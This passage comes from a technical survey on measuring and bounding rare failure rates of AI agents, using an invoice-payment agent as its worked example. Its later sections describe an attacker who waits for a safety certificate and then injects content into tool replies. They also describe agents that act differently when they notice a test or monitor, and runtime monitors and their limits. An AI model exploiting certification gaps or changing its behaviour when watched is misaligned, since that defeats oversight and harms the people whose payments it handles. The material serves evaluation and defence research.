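Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to estimate the per-query probabilities. They used a random 30% of their rewordings to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. The random split made this test easier, because it put rewordings of the same question on both sides.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

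Staged conditioning, also known as subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, and so on down to the target event Fₘ, then

Pr[Fₘ] = Pr[F₁] × Pr[F₂ | F₁] × … × Pr[Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁].

An event with probability 1 in 10,000 becomes four steps of 1 in 10, and a modest sample can measure each step.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this to models that ramble or repeat themselves. Their method, RareTrap, needs a graded measure of severity, such as the length of the response. It works as follows:

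1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random and measure how severe each response is.
2. Keep the worst 100 and set the next threshold at the mildest of them.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts to get 900 new ones, rejecting any change whose response falls below the threshold.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

The estimate multiplies together a factor of 0.1 for each completed stage and the share of the last 1,000 prompts that reach the target. For OLMo-3-7B, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The two completed stages had thresholds of 479 and 992 tokens, and 385 of the last 1,000 prompts reached the target. The estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or about 0.4%, from 2,800 model calls.

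Direct sampling would have found about eleven such responses in 2,800 calls, so the gain at this rate is small, but it grows as the event gets rarer. Each further tenfold drop in the rate takes 900 more calls, whereas direct sampling needs ten times as many. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the estimate was 3.4 in 10,000 from 3,700 calls, in which direct sampling would have found about one case.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four configurations, running it five times in each. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell inside the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

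The probabilities also depend heavily on how RareTrap draws its prompts. It picks random points in the embedding space of a second model, the *surrogate*, and takes the token nearest to each point. Each prompt is therefore a string of 40 tokens rather than a request that a person wrote. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the chance of an over-long response was 54.5% when the model was its own surrogate and 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B was the surrogate. Eshra and colleagues warn that none of these figures estimates how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

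The method suits only some of the invoice agent's failures. An overpayment has a size, so a tester could look first for payments £1 above the invoice, then £5, then £15. A payment to the wrong Hartley either happens or doesn't, and the output doesn't show when the agent nearly made one. The small random changes in step 3 can also miss a cluster of bad inputs far from the others. If such a cluster has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the first 1,000 prompts have about a 10% chance of including one from it.

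### Adding up the harmful branches

All the methods so far give estimates that could be too high or too low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes a search that produces a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm for one prompt.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching a point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. The method assumes that once part of a response is harmful, nothing that follows can undo the harm, as with violations of a safety property. The search can therefore stop at the first harmful point on a path and count the probability of reaching that point as harmful.

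Suppose the model begins its reply to the Hartley invoice with a payment request 90% of the time, with a note to the user 8% of the time and in some other way 2% of the time. It names Hartley Services, the wrong payee, with probability 0.004 after the first opening and 0.01 after the second. The probability of a payment request that names the wrong payee is 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.0036, and the probability of a note that does so is 0.08 × 0.01 = 0.0008. Together, these make up 0.44% of replies, so at least that share name the wrong payee, whatever happens in the remaining 2%.

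This sum is a valid lower bound however the search chooses its branches. The paper's algorithm favours likely branches on which the model's internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. If that resemblance predicts harm poorly, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the best ways to rob a bank. With a temperature of 0.4 and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 1.3 in a million. Direct sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, so it could only place the chance between zero and 10%. That upper bound corresponds to about 35 responses, so direct sampling had almost no chance of finding a harmful one.

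A bound this small can still rule out a deployment. If users sent that prompt a million times under the same settings, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be at least 74%. Further testing could not overturn this unless the classifier that labelled the answers was wrong.

The search cannot show that a model is safe, because the branches it hasn't explored might all be harmful. In the bank example, the true rate could be two in a million or one in twenty. If the search finds no harmful branches, its lower bound on the probability is zero. A higher bound for one model than for another doesn't show that the first is more dangerous, since the search may have worked better on it.

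To get an upper bound, the tester would have to count all the unexplored probability as harmful. In the Hartley example this gives 0.44% + 2% = 2.44%, provided that the tester cares only about the first payment in each reply and has followed the two main openings as far as the payee's name. This can work for a short, structured output such as a payee's name. For free text, most of the probability is spread over very many branches, so the upper bound stays close to 100%. *BEAVER*, which also explores the output distribution systematically, is therefore more promising for the agent's choice of payee than for its messages to users.

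### Estimates, bounds and agents

None of these shortcuts replaces the upper confidence bound from direct sampling. A company can use them to reject a bad agent cheaply, or to find the invoices on which to spend its direct test runs. If they all give rates below its target, it still needs the clean runs before it can report a bound. (Conformal calibration can bound how long a model takes to produce an unsafe output, but it needs labelled past cases.)

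None of the five studies above ran its method on an agent that takes several steps with real tools. An extension to such agents would have to account for the environment as well as the model. For instance, the output tree would need a branch for each reply the bank might give, and the tester would have to know each reply's probability or hold the replies fixed.

| Method | What it gives | Variation it covers | Tried on multi-step agents? |
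|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Estimate, lower bound and upper bound | Whatever the tester varies | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | Model's sampling, for one prompt | No, only a formula for conversations |
| Extrapolation from a less safe version | Estimate, tested mainly as a ranking | Model's sampling, for one prompt | No |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Estimate | Inputs, and the model's sampling through each query's probability | No, only multiple-choice questions about actions |
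| Staged conditioning | Estimate | Inputs, from an artificial distribution | No |
| Output-tree search | Lower bound, and a useful upper bound only for short outputs | Model's sampling, for one prompt | No |

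## When does a measured failure rate stop applying?

Suppose the invoice company finishes its 2,995 clean runs and reports that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment. That figure describes one agent, on invoices drawn from D, in the test environment, as scored by the company's checkers. Deployment can differ from the test in each of these respects, and some differences make the figure far less reliable than others do.

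### Changed inputs

Let D′ be the distribution of invoices after deployment, and let f(x) be the chance that the agent pays the wrong supplier on invoice x. The tested rate p is the average of f under D, and the deployed rate p′ is its average under D′. If the agent stays the same, two bounds relate p and p′.

The additive bound uses the total-variation distance d = ½ Σ |D′(x) − D(x)|, which is the share of invoices one would have to swap to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case the agent gets every removed invoice right and every new one wrong, so

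p′ ≤ p + d.

The multiplicative bound uses the largest likelihood ratio M, the biggest factor by which any invoice has become more common. Since D′(x) ≤ M·D(x) for every x,

p′ ≤ M·p.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on when a reasoning model should decline to answer, uses the additive bound. It also states that if the model and the checker stay the same, outcomes cannot shift by more than the inputs did.

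For example, suppose 1% of the test invoices came from suppliers with near-identical names, and the agent gets one in ten of those wrong and all others right. Its failure rate in testing is then 1 in 1,000. The table shows both bounds as these invoices become more common.

| Lookalikes in deployment | d | Additive bound | M | Multiplicative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.001 | 0.2% | 1.1 | 0.11% |
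| 2% | 0.01 | 1.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 0.04 | 4.1% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9.1% | 10 | 1.0% |

The multiplicative bound equals the true rate in every row. The additive bound is eleven times the tested rate when one invoice in 100 has changed. It stays within 2 in 1,000 only if no more than one invoice in 1,000 has changed.

However, the multiplicative bound is useless if a supplier starts sending a kind of invoice that had no chance of appearing in the test, because M is then infinite. The company can combine the two bounds by setting aside the kinds of invoice whose ratio exceeds some finite M. If those make up a share ε of the new invoices, then p′ ≤ M·p + ε. With M = 2 and ε = 0.5%, a tested failure rate of 0.1% implies a rate of at most 0.7% on the new invoices.

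Shifts in practice can be large. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. In one dataset it uses, 6.25% of the evaluation pool is out of scope, compared with 18.18% of the official test traffic. If the measured failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the additive bound on the failure rate after a shift of that size is 12% and the multiplicative bound is 0.29%, provided the mix within each kind of request stays the same. When out-of-scope requests reached 30%, the share of the system's answers that were correct fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data by the exact likelihood ratio brought it back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

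The right answer can also change while the invoices look the same. Suppose Hartley Supplies sells its business to Hartley Services and the old invoices keep arriving. Comparing the invoice texts gives d = 0 and M = 1, yet payments that used to be right are now wrong. The bounds still hold if x includes the true payee as well as the text, but then the company must know the true payee to compute them. Monitoring is slow to detect this kind of change. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 probes detected only 11.3% of shifts at a severity of 2.5%.

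A change in how often each answer is the right one is easier to catch, provided the company counts the agent's decisions. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), every detector that relied on the model's confidence or on a numerical representation of the inputs missed such changes, while a simple test on the counts of the model's decisions caught 95% to 99% of them. The invoice company could compare how often the agent now pays each supplier with how often it did so during the test.

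Someone also has to supply a value for M. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a study of power-grid overloads, notes that the likelihood ratio is unknown when the operator's own controller causes the shift. It instead calibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions, which requires more labelled cases but no model of the shift.

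### An attacker who waits for the test to end

Both bounds are useful only if something limits the change. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who chooses inputs after seeing how the system and its defences respond. Such an attacker can make the change as large as they like and choose when to make it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) calculates how much harm such an attacker can do after a system has passed its test.

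In Singh's model, an evaluator observes runs one at a time and records whether the bad event occurred. After some number of runs S, the evaluator issues a permanent certificate and stops looking. The attacker can tamper with what the agent reads, such as replies from its tools. If the attacker does not tamper, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce. The attacker sees the certificate and can still tamper afterwards. The agent's own model need not be deceptive.

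The attacker's strategy is to do nothing until the certificate arrives and then attack every run. Let v be the chance of a bad event in an attacked run. Over n runs in total, the expected number of bad events after certification is

v · E[max(n − S, 0)],

where S has the same distribution as it would without an attacker. No test can do better against this strategy, even one that adapts to what it sees or uses private randomness, because there is nothing to detect before S. Two tests with equal pass rates can still leave different exposure, since the one that certifies earlier leaves more runs unwatched. Singh also proves that no other strategy does better against one standard sequential test, assuming that each attack affects only its own run and that attacks are unlimited.

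A longer test does not solve the problem. Suppose that the certificate authorises H further runs, that an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, and that its own rate of bad events is c. Then the attack adds on average at least

H(v − c)(1 − γ)

bad events, and the length of the test doesn't appear in the formula. With 73,000 invoices a year, c = 1 in 1,000, γ = 5% and v = 50%, that is about 34,600 wrong payments. The daily cap would still hold, so they could total at most £730,000.

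The test's statistics are still valid. The certificate is correct for the runs the evaluator watched, and the mistake is applying it to later runs.

Singh tried the strategy on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In each of 48 trials, the agent first passed an assessment of 9 to 16 tasks with no attack. The trial then split into two branches with the same four further tasks, one under attack and one not. In the attacked branches, the agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks, by sending money to the attacker or changing the password. In the branches without an attack, it did so in none of 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. The assessments were very short and were designed to rule out only a failure rate of 30%, so the experiment doesn't show that careful testers would certify an agent so quickly. It mainly confirms that the attack works as well after certification as the theory assumes.

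The attacker may not need to see the certificate. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received a noisy signal that read "review" 80% of the time during assessment and 20% of the time afterwards. The model's stated probability that the assessment was over averaged 7% during assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per trial, compared with 1.41 when the signal was a coin toss. The difference is uncertain because some outcomes were missing, and when Singh filled them in unfavourably, the interval for the difference included zero.

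To stop such an attacker, the company has to cut off the attacker's access or keep monitoring the agent after the test. Singh analyses a monitor that checks after every run whether a range of higher failure rates explains the record much better than an agreed reference rate, and permanently shuts the agent down if it does. The number of bad events in excess of the reference rate then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of runs, even if the attacker can see the monitor's calculations. For the invoice agent, with a reference rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 5% allowance for false alarms, the monitor would stop the agent before it made more than about 125 wrong payments in a year. But the monitor has to receive a report of each wrong payment immediately. If the company finds out only when an unpaid supplier complains a month later, the agent will have completed 6,000 more runs.

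In Singh's live test, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks. Much of the reduction came from shutting the agent down, since it carried out only 12.21 of the 24 tasks on average. The violation rate per completed task fell from about 50% to 31%.

Singh also audited how AI developers report tests with no failures, using one selected claim from each. Three claims included a count. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded in none of ten attempts at one task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering tasks, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of thirteen hacking challenges. The selected claims from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. Ten failed attempts at one task are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% on that task and give no bound for other tasks. The Anthropic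 and Google figures count tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Singh chose the earliest suitable document for each developer, so the audit doesn't measure how common such reporting is.

### Old evidence about a changed agent

A company can also change the agent itself, and then has to decide which of its old runs still count. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, answer this by replaying the old logs. They take each recorded run and find the first step at which the changed agent would have done something different. The harm rate after the change splits into three parts:

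Pr(harm) = Pr(harm, run unchanged) + Pr(harm, run stopped) + Pr(harm, run continues differently).

The log is enough to determine the first part. The company can determine the part about stopped runs by deciding how to count them, provided the log shows whether any harm occurred before the stop. When Zhao and colleagues removed the step-by-step record of harm, the highest harm rate they had to allow for rose from 6.4% to 15.9%. No log shows what happens in a run that continues in a new way.

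Suppose the invoice company lowers the limit per run from £100 to £50. Logged runs that paid £50 or less would go the same way as before. But the scaffold would now block the £84 payment to Hartley Supplies, and the agent might then give up, pay £50 on account or try another payee. The old log doesn't show which of these it would do.

Zhao and colleagues used 7,200 logged runs of a coding agent to estimate the harm rate under two new rules that refuse risky actions and let the agent try again. From the log alone, they could only place the rate between 24.4% and 34.5% under the first rule and between 10.0% and 45.1% under the second. They then restored each run to its saved state just before the first refusal and reran it from there. This gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. With a limit of 25%, both methods reject the first rule and approve the second.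 Treating each refusal as the end of the run would have given 24.45% for the first rule, which would have been wrongly approved. The reruns needed 15% as many agent calls as testing both rules live.

The additive bound is tighter here. If a restored run differs from a live one by total-variation distance γ, the harm rate shifts by at most γ times the share of runs that continue differently. For the rule that changed 14% of runs, γ = 0.05 shifts the rate by at most 0.7 percentage points. However, the reruns underestimated the harm rate in all four live comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. An error of 0.8 points is small for a rate of 28% but is eight times the invoice agent's target.

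When the model changes, much less of the old evidence can be reused. Given the logged inputs and random seeds, the old model reproduced all of its logged runs, and the new one reproduced 0 of 99. The new model may still have the same harm rate, but the log is not enough to establish that. Bounding the difference between the models doesn't help either. If their output distributions differ by a total-variation distance of 0.01 at each step, their distributions over ten-step runs can differ by up to 0.096. A harm rate of 1 in 1,000 measured on the old model then guarantees only that the new model's rate is at most 9.7%.

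Changing the prompt has a similar effect, because the model reads the prompt at the first step of every run. Adding a tool does too, if the scaffold describes the tool in the prompt. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) limits its error bounds in the same way. They apply to one generating model with fixed sampling settings, one system prompt and one distribution of prompts, and changing the model, its settings or the prompts requires a new labelled sample.

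A company can still reuse its old inputs to test a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model and has the new model continue them. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, this method was better than sets of deliberately difficult prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall, and it gave better estimates of the rate in six of nine categories of disallowed content. The estimates can still be wrong because people may use the new model differently, or because the simulated tools may not behave like the real ones. The study separates these two errors by rerunning the new model on its own later traffic, which leaves only the second. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is to run the new model on last month's invoices against a simulated bank.

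### Tests that the team has already used

Suppose the agent makes three wrong payments on 3,000 test invoices. The team adds the correct payee for each of those three invoices to the prompt and reruns the test, which now shows no failures. The rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, but the agent is no better on any other invoice. The rule assumes that the team chose the agent without looking at the test invoices, but the team used them to write the new prompt.

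Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, for agents that improve themselves over many rounds against a fixed benchmark. They distinguish adaptation to the benchmark from two more familiar errors: picking the luckiest of several candidates in a round, and testing so often that some candidate passes by chance. Standard corrections for multiple tests handle those two errors but not the adaptation.

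Their method, REUSE, tells the team only whether a candidate was accepted, and keeps the scores and individual failures secret. The test set can then influence the next candidate only through the list of past decisions, and there are finitely many such lists. With K candidates per round, the number of possible histories before round t with p acceptances is

C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ,

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose the accepting rounds. Each history leads to candidates that do not otherwise depend on the test set, so an ordinary test is valid for each one. REUSE divides the total error allowance among all of them. Before round 10, with three acceptances and eight candidates per round, there are already 43,008 histories, so later candidates need much stronger evidence.

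The sum is much smaller for a company that just wants one agent to pass. If it stops at the first pass, every attempt before the current one must have failed, so each attempt has only one possible history. Ten attempts therefore involve ten agents, and each gets a tenth of the 5% allowance. The company can use the same 5,296 invoices for all ten attempts and pass the first agent that makes no wrong payments. The team must not see which invoices went wrong, so it needs a separate set to learn from.

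Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task in which a language model repeatedly modified a program that classifies forest cover. Over 30 runs with 2,000 test examples each, the simple method of accepting the best-scoring candidate accepted 75 changes that brought no improvement on held-out data, nearly a fifth of its total. For the worst method, the share was 20.7%. REUSE accepted none. The final programs were still about equally good, with gains of 7.04 percentage points for the simple method and 7.02 for REUSE. Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that reusing benchmarks causes less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts.

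Reuse may do little harm to a team that wants a better agent but still invalidate a bound on rare failures. The simple method overstated its final improvement by 0.43 percentage points, which matters little for an ordinary accuracy score but is more than four times a failure target of 0.1%. The experiment did not involve agents or safety, so it doesn't show how large the error would be when measuring wrong payments.

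### Runs that share something

The rule of three also assumes independent runs. Suppose the invoice agents write notes to a shared memory, and one of them wrongly records that Hartley invoices go to Hartley Services. Every agent that reads the note may repeat the mistake, but a test in which no agent writes such a note will show none of these failures.

Say that the test has n runs in groups of m that share a memory, and that ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group. The variance of a group's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs, so the test is worth only

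n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. This number is the effective sample size. For 3,000 clean runs in 60 groups of 50:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 1,515 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 508 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

The formula comes from variances, but it is also reasonable for a test with no failures. When p is small, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that a group has at least about an mp/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) chance of containing a failure, whatever the pattern of dependence.

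A clean test gives no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same. Without outside evidence about ρ, the company should treat each group as one trial and use the last row. In that case, only more groups help, not more runs per group.

Resetting an agent's memory before each test run makes the runs independent, but the test then no longer matches deployment. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect in a relay, where a second agent continued from files left by a first. The second agent violated the sandbox's policy in 17.8% of runs from a clean start, compared with 11.5% in the actual relay. Starting it from the saved files gave rates of 11.8% to 11.9%. The clean start overstated the violation rate here, but it could understate it in another system.

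In the same relay, the rate at which both agents violated the policy was four times the product of their separate rates. If two agents each fail in 1 run in 1,000, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. In one 2026 incident, many agents running the same model exchanged messages and misbehaved together, so their failures were not independent.

### Mistaken judges and agents that notice the test

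The people or models that score the runs make mistakes, but the measured failure rate can be corrected if their error rates are known. Let s be the share of wrong payments that the judge catches, f the share of correct payments that it wrongly flags, and θ the true failure rate. The judge flags a share r = sθ + f(1 − θ) of all runs, so θ = (r − f)/(s − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that false alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the judge catches 90% of wrong payments and flags 0.5% of runs, θ is 0.11% when f is 0.4% but 0.22% when f is 0.3%. A judge that flags nothing is reassuring only if someone has measured s. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model judging agents that handle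 transactions caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. With s at 0.2, a run of 2,995 unflagged payments bounds the true rate at only 1 in 200. The company has to measure s and f again after it changes the agent, because a new model's style can change the judge's errors even on identical prompts, according to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025).

An agent may also behave differently because something in its prompt suggests a test or a monitor. Zhao and colleagues told their coding agent about a rule that would stop risky actions, and it aborted 181 of 400 runs, more than the logs from unannounced conditions predicted. When they applied the same rule without announcing it, the predictions held. No formula like the one for judges corrects for this, because the company would need to know the failure rate without the cue, which is what it set out to measure. It can compare runs on the same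 invoices with and without a suspected cue, but this only detects cues that someone thought to vary and might miss others, such as an invoice date two years in the past.

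## How can an agent be checked as a Markov chain or decision process?

A failure rate per run treats the whole run as one event. The invoice company's estimate is therefore the same at the tenth step as at the first, even if the agent has by then found two Hartleys in the supplier directory. A Markov chain models the run as a series of moves between states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state, so it gives a chance of harm from any point in the run. Engineers have modelled the reliability of ordinary software this way since at least 1980, and several groups now fit such chains to language-model agents.

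### From traces to a harm probability

Suppose the company has traces of 1,000 finished runs, 5,000 steps in all (the numbers are illustrative). To keep the example small, the scaffold ends a run as soon as the gate (its payment checks) refuses a payment. The company then builds the chain in five steps.

*ProbGuard* maps each moment of a trace to an abstract state, defined by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions chosen by a domain expert. The full state includes the whole conversation, the bank balance and the supplier directory, so two traces are unlikely to share a full state. With n questions there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states. The invoice agent needs five abstract states: working, bad payment proposed, wrongly paid, blocked and finished.

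Of 5,000 steps in the working state, 990 led to a finished run, 10 to a bad proposal and 4,000 to another working step, so the estimated transition probabilities are 0.198, 0.002 and 0.8. One of the ten bad proposals named a wrong but approved payee and passed the gate. The gate blocked the other nine, which named unapproved payees or exceeded a limit.

**Smooth the counts.** A transition that never occurred in the traces would get probability zero, which may only mean that the company tested too little. Laplace smoothing adds a small constant α to every count. If nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, nᵢ the total number of moves out of i, and kᵢ the number of states that can follow i, the smoothed estimate is

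(nᵢⱼ + α)/(nᵢ + kᵢα).

*ProbGuard* sets α = 1 and smooths only the transitions that the expert considers possible. For the invoice agent, a proof about the gate can rule out the transition from "unapproved payee requested" to "paid", so its probability stays at exactly zero.

**State the property.** Computation tree logic (CTL) describes what happens along the possible paths of a system. The formula AG ¬unsafe means that on all paths (A), at every point (G), the state is not unsafe. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, replaces "all paths" with a probability. The company's target becomes

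P≤0.001 [F wrongly paid],

where F means "eventually". The formula is true if the chance of ever reaching the wrongly-paid state is at most 1 in 1,000. Writing P=? instead asks for the probability itself.

**Compute the probability.** Let h be the chance of eventual harm from the working state. Either the next step produces a bad proposal that passes the gate, or the agent keeps working and faces the same chance again:

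h = 0.002 × 0.1 + 0.8h, so h = 0.0002/0.2 = 0.001.

With more states there is one such equation for each, and model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve them together.

Smoothing, which adds one to every count, would have changed the pass rate at the gate from 1 in 10 to 2 in 12 and raised the harm probability from 0.1% to 0.18%. The effect is much larger in a small test. If 30 runs of five steps each contain no bad proposal, the smoothed chain gives a harm probability of 1/32 × 1/2, or 1.6%. Both numerators come entirely from the added counts.

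Without smoothing, the result equals the share of runs that ended in a wrong payment, 1 in 1,000. The two are always equal when every trace starts in the same state and runs to its end, even if the agent is not Markov, because the chain visits each state as often, on average, as the recorded runs did. The chain therefore adds no evidence about the overall failure rate, and a company that only wants that rate can count runs instead.

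The chain is useful for other predictions. If the company limits each run to five steps, the predicted harm probability is 0.1% × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 0.067%. The chain can also predict the effect of changing one transition, or how risky a run has become after three steps. These predictions do depend on the Markov assumption.

### One agent under three assumptions

The calculation above treats every transition probability as known. Ten bad proposals in 5,000 steps are only a sample, and the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.004 for the chance per step. An interval model keeps the whole range. With the finishing probability fixed at 0.198 and the gate share at one in ten, the harm probability lies between

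0.1 × 0.001/0.199 ≈ 0.05% and 0.1 × 0.004/0.202 ≈ 0.2%.

The range is too narrow because the gate share is also an estimate. One pass in ten proposals is compatible with a true share from 0.3% to 45%. If the company also varies this share, the range's upper end rises to almost 0.9%.

The third version is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which some moves are choices with no probabilities attached. From the working state, the model may choose to finish, continue, request a payment to a wrong approved payee, or request a payment that the gate refuses. The checker looks for the choices that make harm most likely. A model that names Hartley Services at the first step causes a wrong payment with probability 1. No choice gets a payment past the gate to an unapproved payee, so the worst-case probability of that harm is 0. The induction proof of the daily cap also covered every choice.

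| Assumption about the model | Wrong approved payee gets paid | Payment that the gate refuses goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses with the estimated probabilities | 0.1% | 0 |
| Chooses with probabilities in the interval | 0.05% to 0.2% | 0 |
| Chooses freely | 0 to 100% | 0 |

The three rows use the same states and the same gate, and only the set of permitted model behaviours grows from row to row. Gross (2026) explains in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* that fixing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) resolves every choice and turns a decision process into a Markov chain. Intervals lie between the two, giving the chain if they shrink to single numbers and the worst case if they widen to cover everything from 0 to 1. Worst-case and probabilistic analysis are therefore special cases of one formalism. The second column of results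 is the same in both because it depends only on code.

The gate is deterministic, so "one in ten" describes which bad payments this model tends to propose. That figure no longer holds in the third row, where the model's choices are unconstrained. If the company had a random audit that stopped any bad payment with 90% probability, the worst case would be 10%, since a blocked proposal ends the run. If the model could try again after each refusal, the worst case would return to 100%.

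Other intermediate approaches fix some probabilities and leave something else unspecified. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) consider policies that rely on fallible components, such as a detector of personal information that misses some cases. They take each component's failure probability as given, allow any correlation between the failures, and compute an upper bound on the chance that the agent violates the policy. If two detectors each miss 1% of cases, the bound has to allow for both missing the same 1%.

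Researchers have done something similar with shields, which block an agent's unsafe actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes classical shielding as aiming to ensure that nothing bad ever happens. The invoice gate is a classical shield against unapproved payees. But when an agent might pay the wrong approved payee, a shield could at best keep the probability of harm below some limit.

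### Monitors that learn the model

*ProbGuard* monitors a running agent with a learned Markov chain. Before each action, it finds the agent's abstract state, looks up the probability that the run stays safe from there, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each action can be harmless alone, so a rule that reacts only to the violation would act too late to prevent it.

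The monitor can intervene by stopping the run, or by adding a warning to the prompt and letting the model choose again. The effect of a warning depends on how the model responds to it. The chain doesn't describe that response, because *ProbGuard* learns the chain from runs recorded before deployment.

In the household tests, the agent used GPT-4o-mini:

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
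|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the run, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Text warnings cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and kept four fifths of the completed tasks. The strictest stopping rule cut unsafe runs by 94%, but completed only about a sixth as many tasks as the unmonitored agent. Dantas and colleagues point out that the two-thirds reduction comes from one household-agent study, and that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons.

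The second set of tests used Apollo, a driving system made of neural networks and hand-written logic rather than a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of those seven warnings came less than one second ahead, which leaves a car little time to react.

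*ProbGuard* also states how many traces are needed to learn a reliable chain. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chain's safety probability is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the driving chains needed between 185 and 1,016 traces and the household chains between 530 and about 100,000. The experiments used 30 traces per chain, which *ProbGuard* acknowledges is too few for certification, because the aim was to see whether the monitor helps in practice. It did help, so the results support the monitor as a heuristic, but the guarantee doesn't apply to the chains used in the experiments.

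Even a chain that met the bound could give safety estimates that are off by ten percentage points. At θ = 0.9, that error is as large as the gap between the threshold and certain safety, so a state that is 99% safe could be scored at 89% and trigger the monitor.

The number of samples required grows so much because it rises with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how far small errors in the transition probabilities can spread into the final answer. The conditioning number was between 1 and 481 for the household chains, but 10⁷ to 10⁸ for driving, because a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps. *ProbGuard* therefore drops smoothing for driving and accepts a guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks, instead of every CTL property at once.

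In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes learning the model during deployment. An inspection layer translates the agent's inputs and outputs into events, each of which is a transition in a state model. An online learning procedure uses these events to build and continually update a Markov decision process, and a probabilistic model checker verifies quantitative properties of the current model in real time. Koohestani argues that traditional verification suits agents poorly, and that the useful question is how probable a failure is within given constraints.

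A model that keeps learning can track an agent whose behaviour changes, for example after the provider updates the language model. But it learns slowly about rare events. If an update doubled the invoice agent's rate of wrong payments from 0.1% to 0.2%, the company would make one extra wrong payment every five days, and the model could learn from it only if somebody noticed and labelled it.

A monitor that runs alongside the agent needs states that the scaffold can observe. The household robot can sense whether the stove is on, but the invoice scaffold can't detect when the agent has entered the state "bad payment proposed", because that depends on the true supplier. The chain in the worked example is useful for analysing labelled traces afterwards, but a live monitor would need states such as "the directory search returned two similar names".

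### What an abstract state forgets

The main objection to this approach is that a language model conditions on everything in its conversation, while a Markov chain conditions only on the current state. If the state included the full conversation and everything outside it that affects the run, the process would be Markov, but each state would occur about once, too rarely to estimate transition probabilities by counting. Abstraction makes counting possible by merging states with different histories, but the merged states may have different transition probabilities.

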